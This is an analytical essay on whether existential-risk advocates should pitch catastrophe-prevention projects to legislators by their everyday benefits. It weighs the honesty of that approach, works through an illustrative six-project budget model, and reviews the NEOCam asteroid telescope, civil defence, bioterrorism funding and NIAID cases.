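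Offering a true reason for a policy is different from implying that it is your main reason. A legislator can check the claim "This network would spot flu outbreaks earlier," and it is just as true if the speaker is mainly worried about engineered viruses. But "We founded this group because too many people die of flu" is a claim about the speaker's motives, and for many advocates it would be a lie. An advocate can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by describing the group's history but leaving out everything that would reveal what its founders feared.

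A staff member might ask whether flu is really why the group exists. An honest advocate could answer that they are mostly worried about engineered pandemics, but that the flu benefits are real and would justify the cost by themselves. An advocate who would dread that question is probably relying on a false impression. Many longtermists have published their reasons online, where a curious staff member could find them in a few minutes. This makes deception harder to sustain but doesn't excuse it, because most legislators have no time to look.

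Motives matter most when the legislator relies on the advocate's advice. The flu benefits are the same whatever the advocate believes. But suppose a senator accepts the flu argument and asks which kind of test to buy. An advocate who wants untargeted sequencing because of engineered viruses can't honestly recommend it for flu alone, since targeted tests are usually better at finding flu. The advocate has to mention engineered viruses or give bad advice. Leaving out catastrophic risk is therefore much easier to defend when the ordinary benefits support the same design.

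Defenders of co-benefit framing often say that it is normal to begin with common ground and explain the rest later. That is reasonable in a long relationship, but an advocate who gets a single short meeting may never have another chance to explain. Once the money has arrived, the advocate also has a strong reason not to bring up the rest. García Martínez's account suggests that an advocate can give the fuller explanation in 45 minutes, at least when the subject is AI.

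### A promise to ask for no more than the ordinary case supports

Shulman and Thornley focus more on what longtermists ask for than on the reasons they give. They propose that longtermists commit themselves in politics to two tests, cost-benefit analysis and altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP). Longtermists could still make their moral case to the public, which might raise AWTP. But even in private, longtermists wouldn't press a government to spend more than the two tests justify, including after it had funded every project that passed.

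They give two main reasons. The first is respect for fellow citizens, whose wishes longtermists have moral reasons to take into account. The second is trust, because longtermists can benefit everyone by working on a problem that few people have a selfish reason to work on, but if voters fear heavy sacrifices and exclude them, both present and future people lose.

Shulman and Thornley compare this to a puzzle by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert and will take him to town only if he promises to pay on arrival. Once in town, the man will have no selfish reason to pay. If the driver can tell that the man wouldn't pay, he will leave him there, so the man is better off being someone who keeps such promises. Longtermists are in a similar position because they need the public's help now and might be tempted to ask for much more once they had influence.

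They suggest that longtermists could make the promise believable by endorsing the policy publicly now, supporting laws that build the two tests into government decisions, and earning a reputation for backing projects that many kinds of people like. Longtermists should also calculate benefits the way a government would. An advocate who counts trillions of future lives and then points out that the cost per life is far below the usual government threshold is mixing two methods. If governments funded everything that passed such a test, most citizens would find the spending unacceptable.

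The promise would address part of the charge of dishonesty. A legislator who learns that an advocate worries about extinction may fear that this year's modest request is the start of something enormous. An advocate who has made the promise can say that it isn't. But the promise limits requests and doesn't require advocates to reveal their motives, so an advocate could keep it while letting a senator believe that the group was founded to fight flu.

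It would also be hard to enforce. Longtermists have no membership list and no leader who could promise on everyone's behalf. An advocate could stay within the rules by choosing generous estimates, since nobody can check whether a package cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points or 0.5. It also isn't clear that ControlAI's ban would satisfy those rules, because its value depends on disputed guesses about whether it would prevent billions of deaths and how much it would delay medical advances.

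When Shulman and Thornley posted a draft online, Ord objected to any suggestion that it is undemocratic to appeal to the interests of future people, and he saw nothing wrong with making a moral case to representatives directly. He argued that citizens elect representatives to use their judgement, and that representatives may act on the country's ideals as well as its narrow interests. They can also see something before the public does, explain why it matters, and lead people towards it. Ord said we admire great presidents and prime ministers for doing this, and gave the ending of slavery as an example.

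Ord accepted that a government can't carry out a policy that voters hate, but he called this a problem of feasibility. Moral argument is one of the things that can change what is feasible. He wanted advocates to lead sometimes with the benefits to living people and sometimes with future generations.

Thornley replied that he and Shulman wanted more such advocacy, but objected to governments spending far more than citizens are willing to pay. Ord tested this with the example of the American government spending $10 million on a safety rule that saves a tenth of a life on average. At $100 million per life, the rule fails any normal cost-benefit test, but Ord said nobody would call it undemocratic. Thornley agreed, and said that a policy is undemocratic only if its cost exceeds what people would pay by both a large factor and a large total amount.

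At $5 a year each, Americans would support spending $1.65 billion a year on refuges and similar projects. If a president persuaded by longtermist arguments spent $2 billion, the extra $350 million would be about $1 per person, and it is hard to see who would be wronged. Under Shulman and Thornley's commitment, longtermists still shouldn't lobby for the extra money, but Ord would see nothing undemocratic in asking for it openly.

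## How the choice of benefits changes which projects win

Legislators who fund pandemic work to reduce infections every winter have good reason to choose the projects that prevent the most winter infections. Those projects could be a poor choice against an engineered virus. How poor depends on which projects are available.

### Six projects and three rankings

Suppose a government can choose from six projects that cost $1 billion each. Each project has an ordinary benefit, *b*, which arrives even if no catastrophe was ever going to happen. It also has a value, *v*, from protecting living people in a catastrophe, weighted by the catastrophe's probability. Both are in billions of dollars. Each project also lowers the risk of existential catastrophe by *r*, in arbitrary units, so an *r* of 8 is twice the reduction of an *r* of 4.

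| Project | Ordinary benefit (*b*) | Protection for living people (*v*) | Cut in existential risk (*r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine plant | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Hospital capacity | 2.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Tests for known pathogens | 2.0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Sequencing that detects any pathogen | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6 |
| Advanced protective equipment | 0.8 | 3.0 | 8 |
| Refuge | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 |

The vaccine plant operates every year, while most of the protective equipment sits in a warehouse until there is a disaster. The refuge is a pure longtermist good, so it does very little for people alive today.

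*v* and *r* can diverge because humanity is very hard to wipe out. In *Owen Cotton-Barratt on epistemic systems & layers of defence*, a podcast episode from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a disease that kills 10% of the people who catch it. Such a disease could kill huge numbers of people without coming close to causing extinction, so preventing it would add a lot to *v* but little to *r*.

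The next table shows what the government gets with money for only three projects and with no cap. Without a cap, a government that counts *b* or *b* + *v* funds every project worth more than its cost, and one that cares only about *r* funds all six.

| What the government counts | Its three choices | *r* with money for three | *r* with no cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* | Vaccine plant, hospital capacity, tests for known pathogens | 3 | 9 |
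| *b* + *v* | Protective equipment, vaccine plant, sequencing | 15 | 17 |
| *r* | Protective equipment, sequencing, refuge | 19 | 22 |

If a government can fund three projects and counts only ordinary benefits, it gets less than a sixth of the possible reduction in existential risk. It recovers most of the shortfall if it also counts the protection of living people. It then gives up $2.5 billion in ordinary benefits but gains $4.4 billion in protection, so even a voter with no interest in future generations should prefer this choice. Ranking by *r* replaces the vaccine plant with the refuge. That reduces existential risk by another 4 units but leaves living people $3.1 billion worse off, which is much harder to ask a legislature to accept.

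### Doubt, caps and correlation

Real legislators would probably count only part of *v*. Someone who half believes the risk estimates, for example, might give *v* half its full weight. With money for three projects, a legislature that gives *v* less than 44% of its full weight makes the same choices as one that ignores catastrophe. Above 44%, protective equipment replaces the tests and *r* rises from 3 to 10. Sequencing replaces hospital capacity only when the weight passes 76%.

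Without a cap, each project is tested only against its own cost, so protective equipment can win funding even if the legislature gives the catastrophe argument much less weight. The equipment already returns 80 cents on the dollar in ordinary years, and the argument only has to make up the other 20 cents. A legislature that gives *v* just 7% of its full weight would therefore fund it, and *r* would reach 17. Under a cap, projects compete, and the argument has to move the equipment ahead of a hospital programme that everyone already wants. Congress's spending bills are much closer to this second case, because each subcommittee works under a limit.

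The size of the cap matters too. If a government that counts only *b* has money for four projects instead of three, it adds sequencing and *r* triples to 9. A fifth billion changes nothing, because the next project on its list doesn't pay for itself. But if the ordinary benefit of sequencing were $900 million instead of $1.2 billion, this government would reject it and get an *r* of only 3, however much it had to spend.

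In the example, *b* and *r* are strongly negatively correlated, at about −0.8. Three projects drawn at random would give a total *r* of 11 on average, so ranking by ordinary benefit does worse than choosing at random. The result would be very different with other values of *b*. If hospitals used sequencing for everyday diagnosis, raising its *b* to 2.8, and clinics used the protective equipment every winter, raising its *b* to 2.6, a government that looked only at ordinary benefits would choose the vaccine plant, sequencing and protective equipment, for a total *r* of 15.

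It isn't obvious which version is closer to the truth. There is some reason to expect a negative correlation on any list that advocates draw up, because they leave out projects that are weak in both respects. A refuge is on the list only because of its high *r*, since nobody would propose one for its everyday uses, while a vaccine plant can be there mainly because of its high *b*. This selection can make ordinary benefits and protection against extinction look negatively correlated on the list even if they are unrelated among all the things a government could buy.

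How much protection co-benefit framing gives up depends on which benefits the funder counts, whether the funder can afford every project that passes its test, and how closely everyday usefulness tracks *r*.

### Does cost-benefit analysis capture most of the reduction?

Shulman and Thornley claim that cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist policy if the government funded every catastrophe-reducing project that passed the test.

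In the example, this is the government that counts *b* + *v* and has no cap. It gets 17 of the possible 22, or 77%, because it doesn't fund the refuge. If it also counted altruistic willingness to pay (AWTP), at Shulman and Thornley's illustrative $5 per American, the refuge would pass and the government would get all 22. But if it had money for only three projects, the refuge would still rank last. Americans would have to be willing to pay a little over $9 each before the refuge displaced sequencing.

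The example can't confirm the claim, because different invented numbers would give a different percentage, but it does show that the result depends heavily on funding every project that passes. Shulman and Thornley point out that measures against nuclear war are good value for saving lives but much less so for reducing existential risk, because on Ord's figures a full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one. Suppose the list also included a nuclear project with no ordinary benefit, a *v* of 3.5 and an *r* of 0.5. With no budget cap, the government would fund it along with everything else that passes and still get 78% of the possible reduction. With money for three projects, it would choose protective equipment, the nuclear project and the vaccine plant. The total *r* would fall from 15 to 9.5, half of what it could have been.

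The true *r* of a nuclear project may be higher than the direct risk suggests. Shulman and Thornley note that a nuclear war humanity survived could leave it more vulnerable to other catastrophes and could change the kind of societies that shape the future.

#### Aligned priorities

Shulman and Thornley first defend the claim by arguing that the two policies would fund many of the same projects. Their clearest example is AI safety. A disaster that ended humanity's future would also kill people alive now, so *v* and *r* should rise together. They make much the same argument about pandemics.

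They illustrate this with a graph that plots projects by American lives saved per dollar and by reduction in existential risk per dollar. Many of the projects that pass the cost-benefit test also rank high on the second measure. But they placed the projects by judgement and say the exact positions are provisional, so the graph shows their view clearly but doesn't add separate evidence for it.

#### Diminishing returns

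They also expect diminishing returns, because any extra projects a longtermist government funded would be too weak to pass a cost-benefit test. Spending was also very low to begin with. They cite about $3 billion in American biosecurity spending in 2019, much of it badly suited to the most extreme threats, and less than $100 million a year worldwide on catastrophic risk from AI. The AI figure is now out of date, since Britain's AI Security Institute alone has a planned budget of about $80 million a year, but the field would still be small by the standards of most government research.

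Early spending in a neglected field doesn't always achieve much per dollar. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people* thought it plausible but not obvious that the first billion dollars spent on existential risk would be very cost-effective. They were especially doubtful about AI, where researchers hadn't yet agreed on the basic approach, and weren't sure that past efforts had done more good than harm, apart from bringing people into the field. If early spending mostly pays for learning what works, later spending could achieve more per dollar, and a government that stopped funding when projects no longer passed the test might stop too soon.

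Jones's model of AI risk gives a rough idea of how much risk reduction a government would give up by ignoring future people. In the main version, a society that cares only about people now alive spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which removes 67% of the risk that money can remove. A society that also cares about one future generation of equal size spends 29.5% and removes 87%. So the first society gets about three-quarters of the second's risk reduction for a little over half the money.

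This supports Shulman and Thornley less than it seems to. Jones assumes diminishing returns by choosing a formula in which each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before, so the model isn't evidence that they exist. Caring about one more generation is also far short of strong longtermism, which would call for even more spending to remove nearly all of the remaining third of the risk.

The result also depends heavily on how effectively spending reduces risk. In the main version, spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. If it would remove only a fifth, the selfish society spends 7.2% of GDP a year and removes 15% of the removable risk. Jones doesn't report how much the more altruistic society would remove in that case, but solving the same equations gives about 54%, so the selfish society would remove little more than a quarter as much.

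Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of AI risk and how easily money could reduce it. The selfish society spent nothing in 33.1% of them, and the more altruistic one spent nothing in 15.0%. So in roughly 18% of the simulations, a government with modest concern for future people would spend money on AI risk, but one that ignored them would not. The risk in these cases is mostly low or hard to reduce, so the altruistic society's spending may not achieve much.

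At the budgets governments consider, returns in Jones's model have hardly begun to diminish. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about $40 billion a year, or 0.14% of American GDP. Under the model's main assumptions, spending all of that on AI would remove about 1% of the removable risk, and doubling the money would remove almost twice as much. Shulman and Thornley expect a few outstanding projects followed by much weaker ones, but Jones's formula has no outstanding projects, probably because a smooth curve is easier to work with. This disagreement matters a lot for Shulman and Thornley's claim, and settling it would take evidence about particular projects.

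#### Projects that undercut each other

Shulman and Thornley's other reason to expect diminishing returns is that one project can leave less risk for the next to reduce. In their pandemic example, safer research removes only half as much risk if a Nucleic Acid Observatory is already in place.

This reduces the loss from leaving out the refuge in the six-project example. If the other projects halved the number of disasters in which anyone would need a refuge, the refuge would add 2.5 instead of 5. The government that counts *b* + *v* would then have 17 of a possible 19.5, or 87%, which is closer to "almost as much".

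Some projects make each other more useful. Early warning of a new virus through sequencing achieves little if nobody has a mask that stops it, and a stockpile of masks may achieve little if most people are infected before anyone notices the virus. In an extreme case, each project would do nothing alone, but the two together would reduce the risk by half a percentage point. A government that evaluated each project separately would reject both. A government that counted only ordinary benefits might buy sequencing because it helps with flu, leave out the protective equipment, and lose much of the 6 units of benefit it expected from sequencing.

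Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, argue that a society facing several possible catastrophes shouldn't necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth the cost by itself. One reason is that paying to avert the first leaves people poorer, so paying to avert the next hurts them more. This effect would hardly matter at 0.14% of GDP, but it could matter a great deal at the levels of spending in Jones's model. If Martin and Pindyck are right, a careful government would sometimes reject projects that pass a cost-benefit test on their own, and its policy would differ more from a strong longtermist one than testing projects one at a time suggests.

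### Why the claim doesn't extend to co-benefits

Even if Shulman and Thornley are right, their argument doesn't show that a government guided by co-benefits alone would reduce existential risk by almost as much. Their test includes both *b* and *v*, and their main calculation includes only *v*. An advocate who leaves catastrophe out of the pitch asks the government to count only *b*.

The argument from aligned priorities does not work for ordinary benefits, because it relies on the same disasters threatening both living people and humanity's future. Ordinary benefits come from handling different events, such as a bad flu season. The same equipment sometimes helps with both kinds of event, but an advocate has to check this for each project.

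The undercutting argument is that weaker projects add little once the government has paid for the strongest ones. This argument also fails, because in the example the government that counts only *b* never buys protective equipment, the strongest project on the list, even with unlimited money. The risk that the equipment would have removed remains, so the refuge, which the government also left out, would be worth more.

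The benefit of preventing pandemics as bad as COVID-19 partly answers this objection. Shulman and Thornley think this benefit alone would justify the pandemic measures on their list. If it counts as part of *b*, the protective equipment might pass easily, and a government with no cap would buy almost everything it should. With a cap, the equipment would still have to beat the hospital programme. This argument also doesn't help AI safety, which has no comparable record of past disasters.

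Baum concluded that people could reduce most of the total risk without appealing to the far future, but he counted actions that could be justified by co-benefits, by the danger of a catastrophe in people's own lifetimes, or by both. Those justifications correspond more closely to *b* + *v* than to *b* alone. He also asked whether each action could attract support, not whether it would beat other claims on the same budget.

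In some of Baum's examples, the ordinary benefit is real but far too small to justify the project. One proposal for preventing a supervolcano from erupting is to drill into the ground around it and draw off the heat, if engineers can find a way. The heat could generate electricity, but Baum thought this probably wouldn't come close to covering the cost. An advocate could truthfully mention the electricity but would still need to cite the risk of an eruption to make the case for drilling.

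### Suspicious convergence

It would be surprising if the best projects for preventing extinction were also the best for public health, though advocates of co-benefit framing may be tempted to say they are. Gregory Lewis, a doctor who has written about effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, warned against claims like this. He imagined someone who argues that giving to the opera is the best way to support the arts and, when a friend says she cares more about human welfare, tells her that the opera is best for that too. Lewis called this suspicious convergence. The opera may do some good for human welfare, but it is unlikely to be the best choice by both standards, and it is more likely that the speaker simply wants people to support the opera.

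Two measures are less likely to pick the same projects as the list of candidates grows. If the measures are unrelated, the chance that they pick the same three projects out of six is 1 in 20. For ten projects out of 30, it is about 1 in 30 million. A positive correlation makes a match more likely, but the two selections will usually still differ, because people who design a project to be the best at one thing tend to give up something else. For instance, sewage tests designed for flu miss unfamiliar viruses.

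Saying that a project is excellent by one standard and good enough by another arouses much less suspicion than saying it is the best by both. Sequencing ranks second of the six by *r* and only fourth by *b*, but its ordinary benefits still exceed its cost. That is a modest claim that an official can check, but an advocate who adds that sequencing is also the best way to spend $1 billion on flu should expect a sceptical reply.

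For this reason, the warning applies less to Shulman and Thornley than it might seem. Their argument requires only that the best projects against extinction pass a cost-benefit test, not that the same project come first by both standards. Under a budget cap, passing is no longer enough, and a project must also come near the top of the government's ranking. Someone who expects co-benefits to lead a government to the right projects within a tight budget is therefore assuming much more agreement between the two standards than Shulman and Thornley do.

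An advocate's bias is a good reason to ask who estimated the benefits, and whether they looked for projects that reduce extinction risk but have little benefit in ordinary years. Bias doesn't prove a claim false, and a longtermist who favors disease detection may also be right that hospitals need it. But if an advocate gives exactly the same list of priorities to audiences concerned about flu and audiences concerned about extinction, the advocate probably hasn't taken one of those goals seriously.

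Ranking by ordinary benefits can be defended even for someone who cares only about *r*, because officials can count flu cases but nobody can measure how far a project lowers the chance of extinction. If the estimates of *r* are bad enough, ranking by ordinary benefits might pick better projects, but only if those benefits track the true *r* more closely than the estimates do. In the original example they don't, since even worthless estimates, which amount to choosing at random, would pick better projects. In the version where clinics use the protective equipment every winter, ordinary benefits would be a much better guide than poor estimates.

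### When a distorted budget is better than none

Even if co-benefit framing leads a legislature to choose worse projects, an advocate could argue that a speech about human extinction would have won no funding. On this view, a vaccine plant, more hospital beds and tests for known pathogens, with an *r* of 3, are better than no projects, with an *r* of 0.

Whether the reply works depends on the chances. Let *P*₁ be the chance that the co-benefit pitch wins the money, and *R*₁ the cut in existential risk from what the legislature then buys. Let *P*₂ and *R*₂ be the same things for a pitch that mentions catastrophe. If both pitches ask for the same money and the advocate can make only one of them, co-benefit framing reduces existential risk by more on average if:

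*P*₁ × *R*₁ > *P*₂ × *R*₂

With money for three projects, *R*₁ is 3 and *R*₂ is 15, assuming the second pitch persuades the legislature to count *b* + *v*. Co-benefit framing must then be more than five times as likely to succeed as the catastrophe pitch to be the better choice. If the catastrophe pitch has a better than 20% chance, it is preferable even when the co-benefit pitch is certain to work. With no cap, the figures are 9 and 17, so co-benefit framing needs to be only about 1.9 times as likely to succeed.

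The two pitches might also win different amounts. If a co-benefit pitch won $4 billion, the money would buy an *r* of 9. If a catastrophe pitch won $1 billion, the money would buy the protective equipment, which has an *r* of 8. In this example, co-benefit framing needs four times as much money to come out slightly ahead.

Nobody has good estimates of *P*₁ and *P*₂, and neither the message experiments nor the requests to Congress can provide them. But an advocate who defends co-benefit framing by saying that it works should be willing to guess these numbers. Many would probably say that the catastrophe pitch has almost no chance, and if so, nearly any useful project justifies the framing. ControlAI's success in getting signatures suggests that this may be too pessimistic, although signing a statement is a much smaller commitment for a legislator than funding a programme.

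The condition leaves out the programme's effect on later funding. Legislators who have paid for hospital beds and flu tests may feel that they have dealt with pandemics, as Tom Frieden feared after Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Suppose the legislature had a 10% chance of later buying the package with an *r* of 15, and the ordinary programme removed that chance. The expected loss would be 1.5, half of what the programme achieved. If the chance had been 20%, the loss would cancel the programme's entire benefit. The programme could also make the better package more likely, because adding sequencing is cheaper for a country that already has sewage samplers and trained staff. If it raised the chance by 20 percentage points, its total effect would double.

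The reply also holds only if a distorted budget reduces the risk at least a little. Spending on hospital beds probably does, but paying many more laboratories to handle dangerous viruses could increase the chance of an accident. If *R*₁ is negative, it would be better to have no budget at all.

Advocates can avoid some of the distortion by choosing which projects to put forward. Four of the six projects have ordinary benefits that exceed their costs. An advocate focused on existential risk could ask only for sequencing, which reduces that risk the most of the four, and honestly defend it as worth more than it costs in a normal year. That would give an *r* of 6 for $1 billion. This would work best for a small request that the legislature doesn't compare closely with others, because a careful chair would notice that the vaccine plant has a larger ordinary benefit. The advocate couldn't do the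 same for protective equipment, since its ordinary benefits don't cover its cost.

Baum also suggested helping such projects by building them into something people are already doing. For example, a government planning a space mission for science or prestige might include a refuge. This reduces the extra cost of the refuge without changing its ordinary benefit. The refuge in the example is worth only $200 million to living people, so it fails at a cost of $1 billion. If a government could add it to an existing project for $150 million, it would pass without any appeal to future generations. The catastrophe argument would still be needed to justify $50 million of that cost.

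## Distortion in programmes that were funded

The six-project example uses invented numbers to show how a government that ranks projects by ordinary benefits can end up with a poor defence against catastrophe. Real programmes can go wrong in at least three ways. Officials may reject or delay a good project because they judge it by a standard that has little to do with the catastrophe. An agency may win money for one purpose and gradually spend it on another. A more powerful group may obtain money that a legislature granted for something else.

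NASA's asteroid-hunting telescope is the clearest American example of a project that suffered because officials judged it by a side benefit. The other cases have strong alternative explanations. In two of them, critics complained that security work was taking money or staff from ordinary health work, which is the opposite of what opponents of co-benefit framing usually fear.

### An asteroid telescope judged as science

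In 2005 Congress gave NASA until the end of 2020 to find 90% of the near-Earth objects (asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to Earth's) that are at least 140 metres across. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025) describes an asteroid between 50 and 200 metres across that astronomers discovered only after it had passed inside the Moon's orbit in June 2020. An impact could have flattened buildings more than 20 kilometres away.

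That would be a disaster, but far short of a global catastrophe as Shulman and Thornley define it. Astronomers have already found most of the much larger asteroids that could devastate the planet. The telescope is therefore good evidence of how governments treat rare disasters, but weaker evidence of how they treat extinction risks.

Congress gave NASA the job without specific funding, according to the National Academies' *Finding Hazardous Asteroids Using Infrared and Visible Wavelength Telescopes* (2019). The report favoured an infrared telescope in space. In visible light, a small bright asteroid can look much like a large dark one, but an asteroid's heat gives a better measure of its size. The telescope would need to be in space because the atmosphere blocks the infrared wavelengths that astronomers need for this.

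Amy Mainzer had been proposing such a telescope, called NEOCam, for years. There was no dedicated money for hunting asteroids from space, so she entered it in NASA's Discovery programme, which holds competitions for relatively cheap planetary science missions. The Space Review's *One scientist’s 15-year (and counting) quest to save Earth from asteroid impacts* reports that she entered three rounds of the competition. In 2015 NEOCam became one of five finalists.

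In January 2017 NASA chose two other missions, Lucy and Psyche. Lucy would visit asteroids near Jupiter's orbit that may be left over from the formation of the planets, and Psyche would visit a metal asteroid that may be the core of a broken planet. Jim Green, NASA's head of planetary science, said the agency was looking for "top science, top scientific implementation, minimizing our technical risk", according to The Space Review's *Asteroid Discovery*. Lucy and Psyche were reasonable choices by that standard, but neither would detect an asteroid about to hit a city.

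NEOCam's co-benefit was its science, which was good enough to reach the final but not to win. Green also said that reviewers had found issues with the proposal, without explaining what they were, so technical problems may have counted against it. Two Venus missions also lost, and prejudice against planetary defence, the work of protecting Earth from asteroids and comets, can't explain their losses.

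The better evidence of bias comes from the National Academies committee, which concluded that Discovery was biased against missions focused on planetary defence, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Space-Based Infrared Telescope for Planetary Defense Gets Boost from National Academies*. NASA takes its scientific priorities from the academies' once-a-decade surveys, which explicitly left out the danger from asteroids. The committee recommended that planetary defence missions stop competing against science missions. The B612 Foundation, which campaigns for protection against asteroids, had made a similar complaint in *B612 Response to National Science and Technology Council report* when NEOCam lost.

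In September 2019, NASA's head of science, Thomas Zurbuchen, announced that the agency would instead build a similar telescope itself, with money from its planetary defence budget. SpaceNews quoted him as saying that NASA didn't need every 140-metre object for science, but wanted to know whether one was on a collision course. The mission, later called NEO Surveyor, had only planetary defence objectives, according to UCLA's *History and Status* (2024). It kept the infrared instrument that NASA had paid to develop for NEOCam.

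| Date | Decision | Expected launch | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | NASA rejects NEOCam but pays for further study | None | None published |
| September 2019 | NASA adopts the telescope as planetary defence | Fiscal 2025 at the earliest | $500–600 million |
| Before the 2022 replan | NASA continues the design | 2026 | $1 billion |
| November 2022 | NASA commits to a budget and schedule | 2028 | $1.6 billion |

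The rejection delayed the project by up to 32 months, though NASA used some of that time to improve the detectors. Lucy and Psyche were due to launch in 2021 and 2023. If NEOCam had won and kept to a similar schedule, it would have launched five to seven years before NEO Surveyor's current launch date.

The competition can't explain all of that gap. The launch slipped from 2026 to 2028, and the cost rose by $600 million, after NASA had accepted the telescope as planetary defence. The NASA Office of Inspector General blames funding constraints for both. Dreier (2020), writing for the Planetary Society, a space advocacy group, had already noted the inspector general's view that NASA had "consistently underfunded" its asteroid observations. Under the funding planned at the time, the telescope might not have launched until 2030.

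By April 2025 NASA had found about 45% of the objects Congress wanted it to look for. NEO Surveyor should need 10–12 years to reach 90%, so NASA would meet the target in 2038 at the earliest, 18 years after the deadline. The delay was bad policy, but it probably won't have killed anyone. An object of this size hits Earth perhaps once in 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact during the six extra years is about 1 in 3,300.

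Quartz reported another explanation, which scientists called a game of "cosmic chicken" between NASA and Congress. NASA's managers didn't want to put planetary defence ahead of science, and Congress had mandated an asteroid survey without providing money specifically for it. On this account, the lack of dedicated funding was the underlying problem, since Mainzer would have had no reason to enter the science competition if Congress had funded the survey.

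Both explanations are probably right, and the new label only partly solved the problem. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* points out that the planetary defence office still had to compete for funds with missions such as Europa Clipper, and that some scientists don't consider its work science. In May 2025 the office had one full-time civil servant.

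The case still counts against relying on co-benefits. Six in ten Americans told the Pew Research Center that watching for dangerous asteroids should be a top priority for NASA, so the telescope's main purpose was popular. But the officials who controlled the Discovery money had to rank it on other grounds. This delayed the project but didn't distort the telescope's design, which went ahead almost unchanged once NASA judged it by its main purpose.

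### Civil defence turns to floods and storms

American civil defence kept its funding while its purpose changed. The Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 was meant to help civilians survive an enemy attack, and Congress dealt with natural disasters in a separate law that year. Spending peaked at more than $200 million in fiscal 1962, when President Kennedy wanted fallout shelters in public buildings. The government stocked them with food, water and radiation meters.

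In the early 1970s federal officials began to promote "dual use", in which the same staff, sirens and command centres would serve in both nuclear war and storms. This suited local governments, which regularly dealt with floods but had never experienced a nuclear attack. In 1981 Congress amended the Federal Civil Defense Act to let states spend federal civil defence money on natural disasters, as long as this was consistent with preparing for an attack and didn't detract from it.

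An advocate worried about distortion would ask for roughly that condition, but it is very hard to enforce. A county official who spends a month on a flood evacuation plan can say that it would also help in a war, and this may well be true. Sirens and radios work for either disaster. A fallout shelter with two weeks of food is much less useful in a flood, so an official who has to show results every year has little reason to maintain one.

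In 1993 Congress widened the act to cover all hazards. The next year it repealed the act and moved its remaining provisions into the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief. The country kept a network of emergency managers used to handling storms, but no longer had a serious national programme to shelter the public from fallout.

Dual use does not seem to have destroyed preparation for nuclear war, since spending had already fallen below $100 million a year by the end of the 1960s, before dual use became policy. Hydrogen bombs had convinced many people that shelters wouldn't save them. The final repeal came after the Cold War, when an attack seemed much less likely.

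In 1982 the Reagan administration openly sought civil defence funding to prepare for nuclear war. Its seven-year, $4.2 billion plan relied heavily on evacuating cities before a war began. Although relations with the Soviet Union were tense, Congress provided much less than the administration wanted, and some local governments refused to take part. Without floods and storms to justify them, many local civil defence offices might have closed. Civil defence did drift towards natural disasters, but a programme devoted to nuclear war would probably have been smaller.

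### Bioterrorism money and ordinary public health

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. Congress then gave states and cities roughly $1 billion for fiscal 2002 to prepare for bioterrorism and other health emergencies. Fear of an attack was the main reason for the funding, and better everyday public health was the promised co-benefit. Co-benefit framing usually puts the everyday benefit first, but both approaches assume that the same purchases can serve both purposes.

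Researchers from the Center for Studying Health System Change visited 12 communities in 2002 and 2003 and found that the money had helped health departments improve their communications and their ability to detect and respond to outbreaks. But many states were short of money and were cutting other public health spending at the time. If a state cuts its own budget when a federal grant arrives, it may add a laboratory post but lose a nurse elsewhere, so counting only the new post overstates the gain.

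The federal smallpox campaign was a clearer diversion. In December 2002 President Bush announced a plan to vaccinate health workers in case terrorists released the virus. The first stage was meant to reach about 500,000 people, but fewer than 40,000 accepted the vaccine. Health departments had to take staff from other work to run the clinics. Smallpox had not occurred naturally for decades, so the vaccinations would bring almost no benefit unless someone used the virus as a weapon.

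Scientists argued about the same problem in research. In 2005 more than 700 microbiologists signed an open letter to the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the government's medical research. They had counted grants for research on bacteria and fungi, and found that grants for germs on the government's list of likely weapons had risen from 33 in the five years to 2000 to 497 in roughly the next four. Grants for other disease-causing microbes had fallen by 27% over the same period.

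NIH leaders replied that this wasn't a diversion, because Congress had added the biodefence money to the existing budget. This is a good answer if Congress would otherwise have spent the money outside medical research, but a weaker one about scientists' time. A laboratory that switches from a common hospital infection to anthrax does less work on the infection even if nobody cut funding for that infection, and grant counts don't measure how often that happened.

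None of this gave much protection against the worst pandemics. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, so an attack could kill many people but couldn't grow into a global outbreak. Officials concentrated on anthrax because someone had just used it as a weapon, and ordinary health benefits had little to do with that choice.

The everyday gains were also hard to keep. Funding for the CDC's state and local emergency preparedness programme fell from roughly $900 million in 2002 to $735 million in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. A health department that had hired epidemiologists because of the anthrax letters would have had to find other money to keep them.

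### The Pentagon and the NIH budget

In 2026 the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that pays for most research on infections, turned away from rare threats and then agreed to help the military prepare for them. In January, the NIH director Jay Bhattacharya and colleagues wrote that NIAID would address the infectious diseases that Americans "currently face", as CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website* reported. Staff were told to delete the terms "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from the institute's web pages. Four employees expected NIAID to give both subjects a lower priority, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*.

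About a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget, or about $2.2 billion a year, went to biodefence and emerging diseases, according to Nature figures repeated in Infection Control Today (2026). A funder who cares mostly about diseases people already have would sensibly cut this work first, so this looks like the distortion that critics of co-benefit framing predict.

Another possible explanation for the cuts to pandemic research is political. *Inside the DoW's Raid on NIH Funds* (Donovan, 2026) traces the attacks on NIAID to anger over COVID-19 and at Anthony Fauci, the institute's former director. Officials who blamed pandemic experts for lockdowns might have cut the research regardless of what anyone had said about its everyday benefits.

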